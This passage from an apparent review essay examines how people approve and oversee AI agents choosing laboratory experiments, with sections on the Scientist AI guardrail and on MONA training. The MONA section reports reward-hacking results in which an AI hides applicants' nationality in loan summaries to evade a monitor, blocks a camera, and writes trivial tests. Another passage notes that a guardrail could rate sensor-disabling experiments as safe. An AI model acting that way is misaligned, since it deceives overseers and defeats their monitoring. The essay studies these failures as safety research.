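Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, tried the agent on two laboratory machines. One pumps a reaction mixture through a lit reactor and measures the yield about once an hour. The operator gave the agent files listing the available chemicals, their concentrations and the range of each setting, and asked for a high yield under greener conditions. The agent wrote out its request as a document for the operator to inspect before it sent anything to the machine. A separate program on the robot's computer checked requests against what the machine could do, and it allowed no chemistry until a technician on site had certified the layout of the vials. Certifying the layout matters because even a correct program will run an unapproved experiment if it draws from the wrong vial.

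The agent picked the first six experiments to cover the range, and the optimiser picked the next 14. A supervising program would halt the campaign after five results in a row with no yield or no detectable product. Möller and colleagues reason that such a streak suggests a faulty instrument, but it can also mean that the conditions in that region give no yield. The agent's campaign had only two zeros, but when people directed a Bayesian optimisation campaign for the same reaction on the same machine, 27 of their 50 experiments gave no yield. If those zeros had fallen at random, a limit of five in a row would have halted that campaign about two times in three with nothing broken. That false-alarm rate is acceptable for a trigger that only calls the operator.

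The best yield rose from 30.0% in the first six experiments to 48.5% in the next 14. The operator then dropped the greener conditions and asked for yield alone. The agent carried all the earlier results into a new campaign, and its first experiment there gave 58.8%, the best of the 23. The people-directed campaign reached 70.9% with its 50 experiments. It had reached 63.9% when it had spent as much on consumables as the agent. The agent's campaign was 13% cheaper overall and used 39% as much starting material.

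Möller and colleagues describe the operator's role as high-level oversight and necessary physical work. That role still took 69 messages, or three per experiment, so the campaign is weak evidence of what the agent would do with a single approval.

### Corrections that changed the plan

The other machine mixes ethanol with a detergent and measures the angle at which a droplet of the mixture meets a surface. The operator wanted an angle within one degree of 65° and told the agent to work in small steps, getting explicit approval for each.

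The agent's program recorded every failed run as 180°, a very bad result. The first failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the machine couldn't make from its stock solutions. The optimiser then kept its next eight suggestions below 20% ethanol. Two more runs failed at 30 to 36% ethanol, near the best results so far, because a lamp had shifted slightly and the camera software could no longer find the droplet's edge. Recording these as 180° steered the search away from its most promising region.

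Möller and colleagues credit the agent with identifying and correcting a measurement failure, but an experimentalist found the problem with the lamp, and nobody told the agent about it. The agent worked out that its own program was handling failures badly. It proposed treating a failed reading as missing, repeating the measurement up to twice, and restarting from the 18 valid results. The operator agreed. The best angle went from 71.4° to 68.1°, and the agent then chose a final experiment itself, which gave 67.8°. It concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with these two ingredients and advised a different formulation.

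| Step | Who decided | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Use five light settings, because the lamp supported only those | Agent | None: stayed inside the permitted range |
| Write a formula for "greener" | Agent | Filled a gap in the objective |
| Optimise yield alone | Operator | Changed the objective |
| Lower the ethanol limit from 60% to 50% | Agent, with the operator's approval | Narrowed the limits |
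| Treat failed readings as missing and repeat them | Agent, with the operator's approval | Changed the rule |
| Choose the last mixture without the optimiser | Agent, after the operator allowed one more run | Replaced the rule for one experiment |
| Change the formulation | Agent, as advice | Would have needed new limits |

The formula for "greener" deserves more attention than a reviewer would probably give it. The agent built it from penalties for catalyst, reagents and light, and the weights on those penalties determined how much yield the search would give up to save material. Möller and colleagues say the formula closely resembles scores that operators had designed by hand for other campaigns. A reviewer who approves the word "greener" without asking to see the formula first approves whatever formula the agent writes.

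The 180° convention was also visible in the program, and a reviewer could have exposed it by simulating a campaign with one failed measurement. The new rule raises a different problem because it repeats a failed experiment up to twice. That is sensible for a droplet on a slide but would be dangerous in a reactor where a missing reading may mean a leak. A change that looks like a software fix can alter the risk, so it should go back to whoever assessed the risk.

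### The Liverpool experiment

A group at the University of Liverpool let a language model choose experiments directly and compared it with chemists. In Yeow, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, a mobile robot combined up to ten of 25 ingredients in a vial, shone light on it and measured how much hydrogen came off. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 proposed 16 vials at a time. After 23 batches, the researchers split the campaign into branches, each with ten more batches, or 160 experiments. Four of the researchers planned one branch, and the model planned the others.

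Written limits applied throughout, such as 5 millilitres of liquid per vial and no acid together with base. None of the errors in the team's log of the model's mistakes is a breach of these limits. They are errors of reasoning and memory:

- From the start, the model treated a platinum salt as if it were pure platinum, although only about 40% of its mass is. Every vial therefore contained less platinum than the model intended.
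- Batch 13 was an exact copy of batch 12, because the model's data-analysis tool had failed.
- In batch 29, the model forgot that 1.25 millilitres of platinum solution had worked best under the current conditions and went back to 0.5, the best amount under earlier ones. The mistake affected all the remaining batches.

The researchers rewound that branch to batch 30 and tried again with a new instruction, but the model made the same mistake twice more. In another branch, they restarted four batches after the analysis failed.

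Requiring a signature on every batch could have exposed the copying, because anyone who compared the forms for batches 12 and 13 would have seen it. But a form listing 0.5 millilitres of platinum solution looks ordinary and safe. Only a reader who remembered the earlier results would object to it, and that reader would already be doing the chemist's job.

People also caught a measurement error that the model could not have detected. During the first 20 batches, the most active mixtures overloaded the hydrogen detector, so their output looked lower than it was. The overload appeared as a split peak in the raw traces, but the model received only the size of each peak. The researchers cut the time under the light from 60 minutes to 15 and explained the change in a new prompt.

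The team measured the winning mixtures 15 times each. The chemists' mixture produced an average of 126 micromoles of hydrogen an hour, and the model's two produced 117 and 103. The gap between 126 and 117 is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. The gap between 126 and 103 is too large to be chance, but there was only one human campaign, and another team of chemists might have done better or worse.

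The model searched more narrowly than the chemists. It tried 75 distinct mixtures in one branch and 64 in another, while the chemists tried 88. In one full 33-batch run, 30 of the 89 hypotheses it named were about repeating or refining the same winning recipe. The chemists weren't especially adaptive either. They planned their first six batches, 96 of the 160 experiments, before seeing any of their own results, so a reviewer could have read those 96 as a list.

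They spent 34.65 person-hours on planning, or 13 minutes per experiment, and 18 of those hours came before the first batch. Möller and colleagues estimate that the model reasoned for about one hour, with twice as many experiments in the same period. A laboratory that adopts such a model to save those 34 hours loses the people who would have noticed the platinum error, unless it uses some of the saved time for checking.

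Language models have also forgotten numbers in simulated work. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a language model solved 6 of 32 simulated drug-development campaigns, and a reference solver solved 26. The paper also reviews 123 failed runs from a set of long campaigns and reports cases where the model lost values from its working memory because it hadn't written them down or had left the figures out of its notes.

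### A rule that ignores its results

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether some agents use experimental results at all. Their agent had to find genes that strongly affect a cell when researchers switch them off. In each of five rounds, it picked 128 genes and then received their measured effects from published datasets. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the effects so that each gene was paired with another gene's result. The table gives the number of strong-effect genes, or hits, that the agent found with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column gives the average number of hits that 640 random picks from 18,000 genes would yield.

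| Dataset | True results | Shuffled results | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 34 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 33 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 33 |

The agent did much better than chance on the first two datasets whether or not the results were true, so its advantage must have come from what the model already knew about genes. That knowledge did not help on the Sanchez dataset.

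A reviewer may think she has approved a rule that adapts to results when in fact the agent follows a fixed list of experiments that nobody wrote down. The usual argument for approving a rule is that later experiments will be better chosen, or safer, because they take account of earlier ones. If the agent doesn't respond to results, that argument fails, and the reviewer can't expect the agent to back away when readings start to look bad. A stop enforced by separate software, like the 2 bar limit in the chemist's plan, would still work.

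The finding has limits. Gupta and colleagues compared how many hits the agent found, and an agent could change its choices in response to results without finding more hits. They tested only small open models and a 2024 version of Claude. It is also unclear whether the results on every dataset contained anything useful to learn. Those on IL2 did, since a Gaussian process found 148 hits there and the agent with a small Llama model found 39, but the Gaussian process did worse than that agent on three of the other four datasets.

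Some newer evidence comes from Liverpool, where Yeow and colleagues restarted GPT-5.1 twenty times from the beginning and twenty times with the results of 23 batches, collecting 320 proposed mixtures from each set. The combination that had done best in the early batches appeared in 2 of the 320 proposals made without the history and 194 of the 320 made with it. So the history changed what the model proposed. However, it also contained the model's own earlier choices, and a model that merely repeated them would produce much the same pattern. Nobody shuffled the results to test whether the model was responding to them or repeating itself.

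How often results come back may matter too. Gupta's agent saw results only four times before its final choice. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, found that language models working alone did best when they chose one experiment at a time. Laboratories often work in large batches for practical reasons. In a campaign that Möller and colleagues cite, Smith and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote users, for six rounds of experiments on making proteins without living cells. Six rounds leave five points at which the model can respond to results and a reviewer can read them before the next round starts.

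### Tests to ask for before signing

A reviewer who can't read a rule can still check how it behaves. The shuffled-results test is the easiest place to start, and any laboratory with a completed dataset can run it. The Toronto group's simulator, which replayed recorded measurements, would only need to return each well's file under another well's name. If the agent still found the best well by about the seventh injection, it would be relying on general knowledge of oxidants rather than on results from the plate.

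To judge safety, the reviewer should compare the experiments the agent chooses as well as its score. She could also give the agent a made-up record of rising pressure. If it proposes 70 °C, as it does when the pressure is steady, she knows not to rely on it to be cautious.

Benchmark campaigns with a fixed budget test whether the agent searches well. Wen and Liu (2026), in *Autonomous Science Bench*, built six such campaigns from published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. An agent orders measurements in batches, and a separate program holds the data, enforces the budget and keeps a record that the agent can't alter. To pass, the agent must find enough good designs and deliver a model that ranks unmeasured designs. Before setting the pass marks, Wen and Liu ran strategies that ignore all results and required each to fail on at least 90% of the ways to divide the data.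 In a biosensor campaign, a simple tally of the catalogue found enough good designs without learning anything, and it failed only because of the ranking test.

They tested ten combinations of agent and model, 18 times each. The best passed 72% of its trials, but with so few trials its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 90%. Agents failed the hardest campaign in 25 of 30 attempts. These scores are some evidence about wasted experiments but very little about danger, because five of the six campaigns replay recorded measurements and the sixth uses a simulation.

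Repeated runs show how much the rule's proposals vary. In Liverpool, when the model had the team's ten background files, the first batches from different restarts varied about two and a half times as much as the batches proposed after 23 rounds of data. Without the files, the first batches varied even more and depended on what the model happened to read. It found the most relevant paper in 25% of restarts, and in half it found a paper reporting that the detergent SDS sharply reduces hydrogen output in a similar system. SDS turned out to be part of every winning mixture, but only 4 of the 20 restarts without the files proposed it, compared with 14 of 20 with them.

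Anyone who approves such a rule is therefore also approving its background files and the exact version of the model. A reviewer's tests may not hold after the model is updated. When Gupta and colleagues reran an agent whose developers had reported 61 hits on the Sanchez dataset, they got 32, possibly because the company behind the model had updated it.

The number of runs limits what a clean record can prove. If 20 simulated campaigns contain no alarming choice, the true rate of campaigns with one could still be as high as 17%. Getting that upper limit below 1% takes 367 clean runs. The droplet campaign cost $15 in model fees, so 367 runs at that price would cost about $5,500. That is much less than an accident would cost, but more than most laboratories would spend on approval paperwork.

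### Calling a person back

A rule that passes testing before a campaign can still go wrong halfway through. Some laboratories limit how often the language model takes part. In *Agent-MD* (2026), a campaign of molecular simulations, a language model helps to set up the work and is available for cases the rules can't settle. Ordinary rules handled all 120 simulation cycles, and a reviewer could have read every rule that ran. The rules flagged one of 15 target conditions for review, but this didn't lead to a call to the language model. The drawback is that such rules can only flag problems somebody described in advance.

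An "AI advisor" from a team at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory instead monitors the results of Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne. When performance declines, it prompts the researchers to consider switching strategy or narrowing the range of experiments. They may ignore it. According to the university's own account (Dailing, *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control*), the team used it to develop a polymer for electronics that performed 150% better than those made with the previous leading method. That figure doesn't separate the advisor's contribution from the researchers'.

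Such a prompt would probably have helped in the droplet campaign, where the search stalled after the first false 180°. In Liverpool, it might have caught the forgotten platinum result, if hydrogen output fell when the model went back to the smaller amount. It wouldn't have caught the wrong platinum calculation, which was there from the first batch and so never caused a decline. A monitor that tracks yield also wouldn't interrupt dangerous experiments while yields are rising.

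Scheduled human checks would cover some of these gaps. *AlphaLab* (2026), which describes agents that run computing experiments, estimates that about one campaign in five would benefit from a person redirecting it. In one campaign, the agent spent 14 of its 50 experiments on a line of work that never improved on its starting point. The paper suggests a brief human check every 15 to 20 experiments, which would mean eight to ten checks for a campaign the size of Liverpool's. The developers base this interval on their experience with computing jobs, where a bad experiment wastes only processor time, so a laboratory that handles toxic materials would need its own reasons for using the same interval.

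Changing strategy also means amending the plan. At Argonne, the researchers who receive the advisor's prompt to switch decide whether to do so, which is reasonable when the risk is a wasted week. As with the raised budget in Toronto, a safety officer who had approved the original strategy would need to know about the switch before it happened. The advisor may also change. Henry Chan, one of its developers, told Dailing that he wants future versions to learn from what the researchers do and adjust their own reasoning in later rounds. A reviewer would then have to test the advisor repeatedly, as well as the agent it monitors.

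## Proposals to judge every step: Scientist AI and approval of foreseeable steps

If a person checks only every 15 or 20 experiments, nobody reviews the ones in between, but having a person review every experiment delays the campaign. Two proposals from AI safety research would judge each step without requiring a person to approve every one. In one, a separate AI system estimates how dangerous each step is and blocks the risky ones. In the other, developers train the AI that chooses the steps by rewarding it only for steps that look useful before they are taken.

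### An AI that predicts and does not act

The first proposal, Scientist AI, comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Bengio and colleagues worry that AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, may turn out to have goals their developers did not intend. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the data so far, each with a probability. Its inference machine would use these theories to answer questions of the form "how likely is Y, given X?"

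Such a system could still help to choose experiments. It would propose those most likely to distinguish between the competing theories, and people would run them. Suppose two theories about catalyst A are equally likely. Both predict a high yield at 40 °C, but only one predicts a high yield at 70 °C. The chemist would learn which theory is right from a run at 70 °C but nothing from a run at 40 °C. The system would compare experiments by their expected information gain, which also appears in Li's formula for self-driving laboratories.

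An informative experiment can be dangerous, so Scientist AI would also act as a guardrail that every proposal has to pass. It would first work out the plausible interpretations of the safety rule. Then it would estimate the probability that the experiment violates at least one of them, and reject the experiment if that probability was above a threshold. The same check could cover experiments proposed by another AI, such as the agent in Toronto. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt an existing language model. Later they would train a new system from scratch, because a model that learns to imitate people may also pick up their goals.

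### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers how cautious the estimate of harm has to be. It compares the competing theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of a danger can't be lower than the estimate of the member who is right, even if the majority is wrong.

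The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible. To decide which ones those are, it ranks the theories by their probability given the data. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The main result is that if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the probability that the true theory had at the start, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

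$$q_t(x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in S_t} \, q_t(x, \tau)$$

for every step $t$ and every proposed action $x$. Here $q_t(x, \tau)$ is the chance of harm from action $x$ if theory $\tau$ is right, given everything observed so far. The true theory is $\tau^*$, and $S_t$ is the set of plausible ones.

In a made-up example, the chemist wants to run catalyst B at 60 °C, and the threshold is 0.1%.

| Theory about catalyst B | Probability given the data | Chance of an accident at 60 °C |
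|---|---|---|
| Stable | 90% | 0.01% |
| Gives off some gas | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Decomposes violently | 0.1% | 20% |

The average estimate, weighted by probability, is 0.08%, which would let the run go ahead. With $\alpha$ = 1%, only the first two theories count as plausible and the highest estimate is 0.5%, so the guardrail blocks the run. With $\alpha$ = 0.01%, the third theory also counts and the highest estimate rises to 20%.

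The result requires the true theory to start on the list with a probability above zero. It also requires exact probabilities, which no computer can work out for realistic theories. The condition on $\alpha$ is the hardest to meet, because nobody knows the true theory's starting probability. In Scientist AI, long theories start with much lower probabilities than short ones. Each ten extra bits of description divide the probability by 1,024. If the true theory needs 50 bits more than the simplest one, its starting probability is below one in $10^{15}$. The guarantee at $\delta$ = 1% would then require $\alpha$ to be below $10^{-17}$, and the guardrail could rule out almost no theory, however far-fetched. SafeOpt's guarantee has the same weakness, since it depends on a norm bound that nobody can check.

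Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data from a process that doesn't change. After enough data, it's sufficient to consider only the theory with the highest product of its probability and its estimate of harm. But the proof doesn't show how much data is enough, and a campaign that chooses experiments based on earlier results doesn't produce independent data.

They tested both versions on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The machine explodes if a payout goes above a limit, so the arms that pay best are also the most dangerous, like reactions whose yield rises until the mixture runs away. A game lasts up to 25 pulls, and the player learns about the arms from the payouts. Before each pull, the guardrail rules out the arms that it rates too dangerous.

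Across 10,000 games, the result depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. With $\alpha$ near 0, it blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average estimate. When $\alpha$ was large, the guardrail also usually underestimated the danger of arms with a true 50% chance of exploding.

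### From one step to two hundred

The most useful result for a reviewer came from a guardrail that was given the true theory, which a real guardrail would not have. Its risk estimates were exactly right, yet with a threshold of 10% per pull the machine still exploded often. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is about 93%, so a campaign can be very dangerous even when each step is judged correctly.

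The guarantee covers all steps at once, so the reviewer accepts the failure probability $\delta$ only once, but the threshold $C$ applies afresh to each step. Adding up the steps gives a bound for a campaign of $T$ experiments:

$$P(\text{harm in the campaign}) \;\le\; \delta + T \cdot C.$$

If $\delta$ = 1%, the limit of 0.1% per experiment now caps the risk of 200 runs at 21% instead of 20%. *TRACE* (2026), which concerns unsafe replies in long conversations with language models, derives the same kind of sum. In that sum, the risk at each turn is an average over the histories that the model's own behaviour produces.

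This is again the bound from the worst permitted experiment, with the guardrail enforcing the maximum. A search for high yields may run many experiments just under the threshold, so the true risk could come close to the bound.

A reviewer who wants to keep the campaign below 5%, with $\delta$ at 1%, can set the threshold at 0.02%, or she can give the whole campaign an allowance of 4% and have software subtract the estimate for each experiment before it runs. If the first 150 experiments have estimates of 0.01%, they use up 1.5%, and the last 50 can have estimates of up to 0.05% each, whereas the fixed threshold would block any above 0.02%. The allowance makes the sum explicit, but someone has to approve it for the whole campaign.

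### Steps that are dangerous only together

Suppose run 40 leaves nitric acid in a laboratory's waste bottle and run 41 adds ethanol. Each run is safe on its own, but the mixture can produce enough gas to burst a closed bottle. A guardrail that checks only run 41 would approve it.

The guarantee in the 2024 paper avoids this error because every estimate depends on all the observations so far. If those observations include the contents of the bottle, the guardrail can block run 41. Scientist AI would have no memory between questions, because Bengio and colleagues want to prevent it from forming long-term plans, so other software would have to include the campaign's history in each question.

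*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem in AI agents that use software tools. The evidence that a task is harmful may be spread over many messages, so the method re-encodes the whole interaction before each action and steers the agent towards ending the task once the harmful purpose is clear. *SafetyDrift* (2026) keeps a simpler record, with 60 possible states, and updates it after every action. Two of the record's three components store the worst level reached so far. That works for a leak of confidential data, which nobody can undo, but it doesn't add up small amounts, so if the method tracked toxic gas, the record would be the same after 200 small releases as after one.

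*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) instead measures risk over complete runs, which allows steps within a run to depend on each other in complicated ways. A laboratory would need many comparable finished campaigns to calibrate it, and few laboratories have that many outside a simulator.

A history also contains only what somebody recorded. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about people's conversations with AI systems, where harm can build up over many exchanges without a single event that reveals it. In the laboratory, the record would not show that a technician had emptied his own flask into the waste bottle.

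Even a complete history doesn't always reveal a step worth blocking. In Rennes, the expert committee attributed the harm to the accumulated dose, and the first symptoms appeared after the fifth dose. A guardrail could have blocked an earlier dose only if its plausible theories included one in which the drug damages the brain once the total dose passes some level. The data from the first 84 volunteers didn't rule that out. But a guardrail that gave weight to such theories would probably also have blocked trials of the other FAAH inhibitors, which hundreds of people took without similar injuries. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution first among their open problems.

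A step can also be harmless in itself but lead the campaign towards danger later. To estimate that risk, the guardrail has to predict which experiments will follow, which requires the rule that will choose them. So judging a single step properly can require the same information as judging the policy.

### What a person still signs

A person would have to approve the threshold, the tolerance $\delta$, the definition of harm and what happens after a refusal. Together these form a rule for deciding, from the results so far, whether to run or block a proposed experiment. The person approves the rule once, before the campaign, so this is policy approval. The rule most resembles SafeOpt's limits, because the experiments it allows also change as results come in. Software judges every step, and the person may see only the experiments it blocks.

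The definition of harm is the most important of her decisions. "Pressure above 2 bar" leaves out toxic gas, as it did with SafeOpt. "Anyone is injured" covers the gas but leaves more to the system's interpretation. Scientist AI is supposed to handle vague wording by checking every plausible reading. For the Wuhan grant's limit on growth, it would have checked both copies of genetic material and infectious virus, and raised a warning if either was likely to exceed the limit. The EcoHealth dispute over definitions might then have come up before the experiment.

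Bengio and colleagues point out that the data can't distinguish "harm occurred" from "the system recorded harm" as long as the recording works. A guardrail could learn the second meaning, and would then rate an experiment as safe even if it disabled the sensor that records harm. They suggest counting tampering with the record as a harm in itself.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take up whether anyone can trust the guardrail itself. Their paper, from July 2026, comes from the research organisation LawZero and several universities. It repeats that defining harm is a moral decision for people to make, and describes the system's central part as a "Predictor" whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Their safety result is

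$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how well each fits the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If the largest share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The researchers give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but they haven't measured either.

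The argument covers harms that need many coordinated errors, such as a guardrail that repeatedly hides the steps of a long plan. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. Mistakes from too little data or computing power matter more for a laboratory, because one wrong answer about catalyst B at 60 °C is enough to burst a vessel.

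The 2026 version also changes the threshold. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answer. In a laboratory, such a limit could allow each experiment to double the odds of an accident. If the baseline for each experiment already includes the risk left by earlier ones, ten such experiments could raise a 0.01% risk to about 9%. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the deployment as a whole, and a reviewer should ask for that limit too.

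### MONA: rewarding a step before its results are in

In the second proposal, each step is judged during training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) starts from reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding what it does. The usual version rewards a step for everything that follows from it, so an AI can learn a series of steps that earns a high reward in a way nobody wanted, even if each step looks harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking.

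MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state $s$, ordinary training favours the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,[\,v(s')\,],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $v(s')$ is the expected total of later rewards from the next state, $s'$. MONA replaces the second term with a score from an overseer:

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. The AI gains nothing by preparing a trick for a later step, because rewards from later steps don't count towards the current step. It can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

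Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small environments, with the same rewards for both kinds of training.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Write thorough tests, then a program that passes them | Trivial tests, and programs that did badly on better tests | Lower scores in training, better programs |
| Loans | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that secretly encoded nationality | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
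| Grid with a camera | Push one box into a hole | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The AI learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this.

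Another loan experiment shows why the overseer's approval must not depend on outcomes, even simulated ones. It replaced her score with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The AI again learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, this time for the frozen copy to pick up.

A laboratory that followed this approach would have an overseer score each experiment from its description and never revise the score afterwards. But the scoring happens in training, so whoever approves a real campaign is still approving the rule that the AI learned. MONA doesn't limit the sum of small risks, and it can't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the AI could still write a program that lists the expected answers. The AI also still has a reason to make its current step look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as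 large as people can evaluate accurately, but too small to do unacceptable damage by itself.

### The price of foresight

Almost by definition, an AI trained with MONA earns less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would have given it a low score, so an AI trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it.

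An AI trained this way loses only the steps whose purpose its overseer can't see even with an explanation. In the line-cutting problem, an overseer who looks only one cut ahead would reject the best first cut, at 1/3, but one who knows the two-cut plan would reward it. Judging a plan is also easier than inventing one, so the AI could still do better than its overseer.

For a discovery that takes many such steps, the loss compounds just as risk does. If a reviewer recognises each useful but strange step 90% of the time, independently, a chain of ten gets through only 35% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could ask a research team or set up a prediction market, in which people bet on how useful a step will be. That would let more steps through but be somewhat less safe. In the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward, and the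 overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested replacing the perfect overseer in the camera task with a trained model. In the original data, the AI hacked 91.5% of the time after ordinary training, while after MONA with perfect approval it never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the AI also never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the AI may have needed more training.

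In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time, because the harm those systems could do was limited and developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens might qualify, but Toronto's 28 finished wells would not.

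Experiments are in one respect easier to judge than moves in Go. A reviewer can see an experiment's value without foreseeing its result, by asking which theories it would distinguish. Scientist AI's information gain measures this before the run, but only for the theories on its list. If all of those theories predict the same result, the experiment scores zero, even though a different result could be the most important discovery of the campaign.
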